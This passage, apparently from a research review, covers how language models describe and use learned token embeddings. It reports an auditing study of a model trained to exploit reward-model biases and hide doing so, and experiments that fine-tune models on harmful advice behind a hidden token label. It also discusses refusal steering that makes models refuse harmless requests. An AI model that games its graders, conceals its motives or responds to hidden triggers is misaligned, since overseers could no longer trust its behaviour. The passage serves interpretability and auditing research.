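Africa and Holmes asked larger models about their word for reckless sports advice, whose embedding had started as a copy of the one for "thing". They used three questions, such as "What does the word ___ mean?", and collected 30 one-word answers to each. They then repeated the questions with an untrained copy of "thing", a control missing from the earlier work.

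| Model | Answers for the untrained copy | Most common answers for the trained word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | object 77, item 8, entity 4 | imbalance 24, slight 6, risky 4, wrong 4, careless 3, negligence 3 |
| Gemma | object 90 | understand 30, lied 19, succeed 14, lie 4 |
| OLMo | object 58, entity 27, item 5 | entity 20, object 16, thing 8, unknown 7 |

On Qwen, "risky", "careless" and "negligence" made up 10 of the 90 answers. At most one answer for the untrained copy could have been any of these words, so training probably produced them. But the most common answer by far was "imbalance", and a reader who didn't already know the concept would have trouble picking out the apt words. Training changed Gemma's answers completely, but to words unrelated to danger. OLMo's answers mostly described "thing", and its trained vector had stayed close to that word, with a cosine similarity of 0.75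 to 0.80.

All three models could use the word to recognise reckless answers, even though Gemma and OLMo could not explain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a model's activation and whether a second model, trained to describe such activations, can put it into words. A poor description is therefore only weak evidence that an embedding has failed to capture its concept.

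Africa and Holmes also tested whether the models' own synonyms could replace the token after further training. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice with the token as the label, then removed the token. Putting it back raised the danger score of the sports answers by at least 0.5 over the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typing the models' synonyms instead never raised it by more than 0.035. On Qwen, the synonyms included "careless", and "Give a careless answer" raised the *original* model's danger score to 0.79. So the word described the trait well enough, but what the fine-tuned model had learned about the token did not carry over to it. When the labels were ordinary English, paraphrases and translations often did bring the trait back.

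This is good evidence that the model did not treat the token and its descriptions as interchangeable. It doesn't show that the token lacked the concept, because fine-tuning may attach a behaviour to features of a label that have little to do with its meaning.

### Whether a description goes beyond a guess

Researchers were asking models to describe trained vectors before work on neologisms began. In 2024, *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* used soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors, trained for tasks such as sorting film reviews or news articles. The describing prompt listed several other tasks with their possible labels, and the model filled in a description for the trained vectors. The best descriptions named every label correctly. Descriptions were better for longer soft prompts, so the method may work less well for a single embedding.

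The same researchers then tested whether the descriptions could predict bias in the model's answers. They trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers, and asked the model which features it was using. The model's predictions tended to be biased towards the associated answer when the description contained one of these words, and were unbiased on average when it did not. This is a better test than judging whether a description sounds right, because a plausible guess about the task would not reveal which of the trained prompts were biased. The researchers acknowledge that they did not edit the descriptions to see whether behaviour would change, and that the descriptions can't necessarily replace the vectors.

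Later work compared descriptions with what the describing model could have guessed without the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had language models read activations and answer questions such as which currency a country uses. On six kinds of fact, a Llama model trained to read activations was right 64% of the time. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the original text did equally well.

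They then taught one model invented facts about fictional people and asked a second model to read these facts from the first model's activations. The second model scored zero on all six kinds of question. When only the second model had learned the facts, it often reported them anyway. In both cases, the second model relied on its own knowledge.

In self-verbalization, the describing model and the described model are the same, so a second model's knowledge can't affect the description. The method still needs a baseline for guessing, because the phrase "a ___ answer" alone suggests adjectives such as "detailed", "exact" or "short". Several of Hewitt and colleagues' synonyms could be guesses from the phrase, and only a comparison with an untrained vector would show how many.

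Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are perhaps the best evidence that descriptions can be more than guesses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They applied this to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known biases in the models that score its answers, and to conceal doing so. AI auditors given the descriptions could find this hidden motive without access to the training data. The describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so it shared the relevant knowledge, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is necessary. A model that describes its own learned embedding already has that knowledge.

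Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited some descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of its plan, converted both versions back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model changed the rhyme about half the time. Changing one claim and predicting a specific effect is a stricter test than checking whether a whole description works. Experimenters could apply it to learned embeddings by editing a long description one sentence at a time.

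Useful descriptions can still be mostly false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the original text or contradicted it. Yet a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state without truly describing what that state does. Plug-in evaluation has the same weakness, since it rewards any text that produces the behaviour.

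### Controls for a self-verbalization

The easiest control is to ask the same questions about untrained vectors, both a copy of the starting word's embedding and random vectors of similar length. If the model also answers "exact" and "precise" for these, or gives an Ancient Greek etymology, those answers are not evidence of what the embedding learned in training.

Varying the starting word would separate what the vector learned from what is left over from that word. One could train the flattery word four times, starting from "accurate", "single", "general" and "thing", with everything else the same. Synonyms that appear in all four lists probably come from the training answers, and those that change with the starting word probably come from that word. This would also show whether "unmatched" is left over from "single" or reflects flattery.

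People who don't know which description belongs to which word could then try to match descriptions to concepts. With seven descriptions and seven concepts, random matching gets one right on average, three or more right 8% of the time, and four or more right 1.8% of the time. From Hewitt and colleagues' synonyms, a rater would probably match "lengthy" to long answers, "unrivaled" to flattery and perhaps "statement" to a single sentence. But the rater would probably match "small" and "tiny", which Gemma gave for wrong answers, to short answers, and could match "solitary" to almost any concept. Three correct matches would not be convincing, so the experiment needs more concepts or several independently trained words for each.

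The raters should see one-word synonyms, or longer descriptions edited to remove any display of the behaviour. The concepts should also include close alternatives. For the flattery word, these could be praise, politeness and enthusiasm. Lek and colleagues used a comparable method, testing whether a judge did better with the right description than with a description of a closely related text.

Free descriptions may also understate what the model can express. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained secret words into models and had other models read them from the activations. Scoring every word on a list of candidates was more accurate than the other methods they tried, for all four describing models. For a learned embedding, the score of a candidate concept *k* could be

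$$s(k) = \log p(k \mid \text{trained vector}) - \log p(k \mid \text{starting word})$$

where each probability is for naming *k* when asked what the token means. The subtraction removes guesses that the model would make anyway. On Gemma and OLMo, "reckless" might turn out to have a high score for the sports word even though neither model gave it as a common answer.

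## Evidence from inside the model

A model can produce the same output through different internal processes. The negated hallucination token and the in-prompt definitions produced almost identical totals, but outputs alone could not show whether they worked in the same way. Activations can help show this. If researchers already know which internal states a model uses for a concept, they can check whether the new vector produces those states, and whether changing those states changes the behaviour.

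Sastre and Rosá suggest that a concept token "may indirectly activate the relevant internal features". They also mention earlier work that found a direction in a model's activations for its tendency to hallucinate, but they did not test whether their token shifts the model's activations along that direction. The closest thing to such a test concerns grammatical number, a much simpler concept.

### A noun taught by pictures

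In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra taught a new noun and its plural to two Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text and have 2 and 4 billion parameters. The paper writes the new tokens as "wug" and "wugs", but the models saw two unfamiliar tokens with no "-s" to mark the plural. Training changed only the embedding rows for these two tokens.

The training pictures showed an invented creature, either alone or as a pair. The captions were identical apart from the new word ("Look at the wug", "Look at the wugs"), so only the pictures showed which word was singular. For comparison, Studdiford and Misra trained other embeddings without pictures, on phrases that indicated the number, such as "One wug" and "Several wugs". Both methods used 15 examples per word. Each was run 50 times with different random starting vectors, drawn from around the average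 vector for 28 singular nouns and their plurals, which favours neither singular nor plural.

The test checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. It used 2,800 sentence pairs, such as "The tiny wug near the cars jumps" and "The tiny wug near the cars jump", with up to three distracting nouns of the opposite number before the verb. Accuracy on both picture-taught and text-taught nouns was above the 50% expected from guessing, with any number of distracting nouns, but accuracy on real nouns was higher. The smaller model scored 74.4% on picture-taught nouns, 67.4% when the pictures showed a different creature, and 69.5% when they showed pink blobs.

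The picture result is informative because the new noun was never the subject of a caption, so training never rewarded a verb form. Training depended on how many creatures were in a picture, while the test depended on the form of a verb, and grammatical number is the obvious link between them. A vector that had only memorised its captions or picked up their tone could not have passed, because "wug" and "wugs" had the same captions. The surrounding words can't explain the result either, because the test sentences without distracting nouns differed only in the new word. The researchers also used held-out pictures, not verbs, to decide when to stop training, so they did not select the vectors for success on the test.

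Training on the pictures probably encoded number in the embeddings through the output side of the models. Each model uses one table for both input and output tokens, so training also adjusted each word's row to make that word more likely after the right kind of picture. The rest of the caption was the same for both words, so a vector used only for input would have received almost no training signal about number. Neologisms used only as input, like those of Hewitt and colleagues, might therefore gain little from training on the same pictures.

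Studdiford and Misra also measured how far training had moved the vectors. They averaged the embeddings of 500 singular nouns (*v*_sg) and of their plurals (*v*_pl), and projected each vector's movement onto the direction between the two averages:

$$\text{movement} = (e_{\text{final}} - e_{\text{initial}}) \cdot \frac{v_{\text{sg}} - v_{\text{pl}}}{\lVert v_{\text{sg}} - v_{\text{pl}} \rVert}$$

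| Taught by | Singular noun | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.164 | −0.118 |
| Text | 0.088 | −0.051 |

These are averages over the 50 runs on the smaller model. All four have the expected sign and differ significantly from zero. The vectors started between the two groups, so a starting word can't explain the movement.

### Interventions fitted on real nouns

Movement in the embedding table doesn't show that the rest of the model uses the difference. To test whether it does, Studdiford and Misra looked for the model's mechanism for grammatical number before adding the new words. Using sentences with real nouns, they found changes to the activations just before the verb that made the model prefer the other verb form. They then put the new nouns into the test sentences and made the same changes to the activations.

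One of their four methods, distributed alignment search, learns a direction *a* of length 1 and swaps the amount of activation along it between a singular and a plural sentence:

$$h' = h_b + (h_s \cdot a - h_b \cdot a)\, a$$

Here *h*_b is the activation in the sentence being changed and *h*_s is the activation in the other sentence. Another method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate which individual activations have the largest effect, then swaps those. The remaining two methods add a fixed vector. One adds the difference between the average plural and singular activations, and the other adds the weights of a probe.

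Each change's score is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the other verb form. Scores were generally above zero for all four methods, for both picture-taught and text-taught nouns. In a regression over the results, alignment search had an estimated effect of 4.27 for text-taught nouns in the smaller model with no distracting nouns, which multiplies the odds by about 70. Learning from pictures instead of text changed the estimate by −0.07, with a standard error of 0.15 (*p* = 0.65). The 95% interval for that change runs from about −0.36 to 0.22, so any average difference is small compared with 4.27, though the high *p*-value doesn't prove that there is none.

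The regression left out attribution patching. When the researchers repeated the interventions with four more pairs of embeddings, attribution patching worked less well on nouns taught from pictures in sentences with distracting nouns. The other results were similar.

The swaps are better evidence than the fixed vectors. Adding a fixed vector could make a plural verb more likely after any noun, even an untrained one. A swap along *a* changes nothing unless the two sentences differ along that direction, because if *h*_s · *a* equals *h*_b · *a*, then *h*′ equals *h*_b. The success of the swaps therefore suggests that the model turned the difference between the new vectors into the same internal difference it uses to distinguish "dog" from "dogs".

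Studdiford and Misra did not try the interventions on an untrained pair of nouns. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a transformer's internal states for untrained nouns were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Giving the untrained nouns the embeddings of trained ones removed the problem. If untrained nouns behaved the same way in Qwen, swapping their activations would have almost no effect.

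The interventions act just before the verb, when the model may already have converted the subject's number into a preference for "jumps" or "jump". The direction might therefore represent the upcoming verb form instead of the noun's number. Swapping activations at the noun would help settle this, as would using the new word as a distracting noun, as in "The dogs near the wug jump". If the new word's vector only makes singular verbs more likely, it should cause more errors there than a real singular noun does.

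### The dispute over patching illusions

Swaps along a learned direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the output as if it had changed a feature, even when the model does not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so normally only the third unit contributes to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter replaces the activation along the direction halfway between the first two units with its value from a run with input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input were 5. The first unit differs between the runs but has no connection to the output. Because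 the direction combines the first two units, the swap uses that difference to change the second unit, which is connected to the output but is normally 0.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over some milk, the right answer is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in an MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each position separately. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, and swapping the layer's whole activation slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept most of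 its effect after a similar removal. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal, reversing it on average, and by 127.5% afterwards.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions. They show that even the third unit in the copying network fails the test, because it keeps only 20% of its effect after the removal. They also point out that the MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 rated as more likely in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a large partial effect from one of them matters.

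The dispute also covers facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction can memorise the answer, and that researchers should fit a direction on many examples and test it on different ones.

The two groups disagree less about good practice. Makelov and colleagues recommend using the residual stream and checking more than the final output, and Wu and colleagues recommend using many examples and separate test items. Studdiford and Misra used the residual stream and many sentences for their alignment search, and tested it on different nouns and verbs before trying it on the new words. These choices make an illusion less likely but don't rule one out.

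Learned embeddings carry a similar risk, because they also come from a search for whatever changes the output. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the search had created a route instead of discovering one. If researchers fit a direction to a learned embedding's own effects, they may likewise find a route that the model never uses for the concept. They can avoid this by fitting the direction on ordinary words first.

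### Why number is a favourable case

Grammatical number is almost ideal for this kind of experiment because it has two values, most English nouns have a form for each, and researchers can easily write thousands of sentence pairs that differ in little besides number. Existing singular and plural nouns also form separate clusters in the embedding table, so training can move a new noun towards one of them.

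Hallucination has none of these advantages, because whether an answer is a hallucination depends on facts outside the text, and no large group of words shares the feature. It also may not have a single direction. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harmfulness do not share one direction, and that a direction can seem accurate because it picks up superficial features of the wording. Methods like alignment search also assume that different variables occupy separate parts of the activations, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) warns that this may not be true of real networks. If the hallucination token failed to move the model along a supposed hallucination direction, the direction might be wrong.

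The number experiment also covered only English and two small models from one family. It shows that learned embeddings can engage an existing mechanism, but not how often they do so for concepts that are harder to define.

### Distance in the embedding table

Even for number, distance in the embedding table was an imperfect guide. Nouns taught from pictures moved about twice as far as nouns taught from text, but the interventions worked about equally well on both. Distance was more misleading in Africa and Holmes's experiments, where the OLMo word for reckless sports advice stayed close to its starting word, "thing" (cosine similarity of about 0.77).

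Two vectors with a similarity of 0.77 can still differ greatly. The angle between them is about 40 degrees, and the part of the token's vector at right angles to "thing" is 0.64 times as long as the whole vector (√(1 − 0.77²)). The token and "thing" also had different effects in the OLMo model that Africa and Holmes fine-tuned on harmful advice. The token brought the harmful behaviour back, while typing "thing" left the danger score 0.11 below the original model's.

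They also recorded the model's internal state (its activations) with the token as the system prompt, and with each of about 1,040 typed system prompts. The *isolation* of the token's state is its distance from the nearest typed prompt's state, divided by the median distance between a typed prompt's state and its nearest neighbour among the other typed prompts' states. Almost any point can look isolated in so many dimensions, so they repeated the measurement with typed prompts in the token's place.

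| Model | Share of ordinary tokens closer to their nearest neighbour than the trained rows | Isolation, frozen model | Isolation, fine-tuned model | Typed prompts, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19–97% | 3.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 66–78% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| OLMo | 2–6% | 1.3 | 22.4 | 2.1 |

The shares cover the words for all the traits, and the isolation figures are for the sports word. OLMo's trained rows were the least unusual in the embedding table, but after fine-tuning its token produced the most isolated state. An untrained row of random numbers was farther from the vocabulary than any trained row, yet its state had an isolation of only 1.5 to 3.0. Africa and Holmes found no link between a row's distance from the vocabulary and the isolation of its state. The separation was absent in the first layer they sampled and appeared between 15% and 40% of the way through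 the network, so the embedding alone could not have revealed it.

### Activation shifts of trained and untrained tokens

A system prompt of one strange token might change the model's state simply because it is one token long. To check this, Africa and Holmes measured how far each label moved a fine-tuned model's state from its state with no system prompt. They then measured how much of that shift each of 500 random typed tokens reproduced.

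| Label used in fine-tuning | Share of its shift that a typical random token reproduces |
|---|---|
| Untrained copy of "thing" | 77–100% |
| Untrained random row | 45–98% |
| Trained word | 12–40% |

Each range spans the three models. Most of the trained word's shift was specific to that word, whereas nearly any one-token prompt would have produced most of the untrained copy's shift. This counts against the explanation that any unusual token would have the same effect. Researchers could run the same check on the hallucination token without further training.

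The check doesn't show that the specific part of the shift is related to recklessness. Africa and Holmes also passed the fine-tuned models' states through the output layer to see which words the label made more likely. On Qwen these included "modern" and the Chinese for "originates from", and on OLMo they included "originated" and "Began". Such words might begin a historical account. The fine-tuning answers had included historical background as a harmless trait for the model to keep, and the label had evidently become associated with that trait too. On Gemma the method found only function words.

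Fine-tuning had also changed the models' weights, so the shift may partly reflect what the models learned about the label afterwards. On the frozen models, some typed prompts moved the state 104% to 138% as far in the token's direction as the token did. On Gemma and OLMo, the token's state was no more isolated than a typed prompt's.

A word for recklessness should produce a state similar to the one that "recklessness" produces, so this isn't evidence against the concept hypothesis. Africa and Holmes want an isolated state because it makes the label hard for users to reach. A more useful test of whether the embedding captures the concept would be whether its shift matches the direction of the shift from an ordinary description of the trait more closely than shifts from unrelated prompts do. Africa and Holmes included such a description among their typed prompts, so they may already have the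 recordings for this comparison.

### Judging harm and refusing

A shift in the expected direction is good evidence only if researchers have correctly identified what that direction represents. Research on refusal shows how easily they can misidentify it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of yoga, a model steered this way refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction might therefore seem to represent harm.

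*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models have separate directions for harm and refusal. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers studied the exceptions to distinguish harm from refusal. At the last token of the request itself, activations grouped requests by harm, with accepted harmful requests similar to other harmful ones. At the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, activations grouped requests by the model's response, with accepted harmful requests closer to other accepted ones. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

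Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so counting refusals does not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Their examples show the pattern:

| Request | Normal answer | After a push along the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
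| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (reversed push) | No |

In the bomb example, the answer would have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful. It changed to "No", which suggests that the direction mainly promotes words associated with refusing. When a reader objected on LessWrong that answering "No" isn't refusing, Zhao and colleagues replied that the effect may be this shallow, and called it an interesting question whether models have a higher-level concept of declining to answer.

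*HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. But researchers still use a method that can mix the two. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculates a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. Models tend to refuse the harmful prompts and accept the harmless ones, so the difference can reflect both harm and refusal.

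### Separating judgement from output for the learned tokens

The direction for a model's tendency to hallucinate may have the same problem as the refusal direction. If "Generate ___" moved Llama along it, that would help explain the extra false answers, but the output-shift hypothesis also predicts this movement.

Zhao and colleagues' method suggests a better test. An experimenter could look for one direction that separates true from false answers in text the model reads, and another that separates questions the model answers from questions it declines. If the negated token moved the activations only along the direction for declining, it would probably just be making the model cautious. The experimenter could also show the model an answer and ask whether it contains ___, again with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible replies. A vector that promotes cautious or negative words should push the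 reply towards "No" whether the answer is true or false.

This test needs answers that Llama can distinguish, and the quiz questions may be unsuitable because no prompt made the model selectively withhold its false answers. Recasting is more promising. The tutor without instructions corrected faulty answers far more often than correct ones, so its activations must contain some information about errors. Researchers could find a direction for errors by comparing the activations for sentences such as "she like reading" with those for their corrected versions. They could then add that direction to the activations for "she likes reading" and see whether the tutor restates the sentence more often when the prompt contains the recasting token. If it does, and the same prompt with a nonsense word doesn't have this effect, the learned embedding would be making the tutor's recasts depend on whether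 the model represents the sentence as containing an error, even when the sentence is correct.
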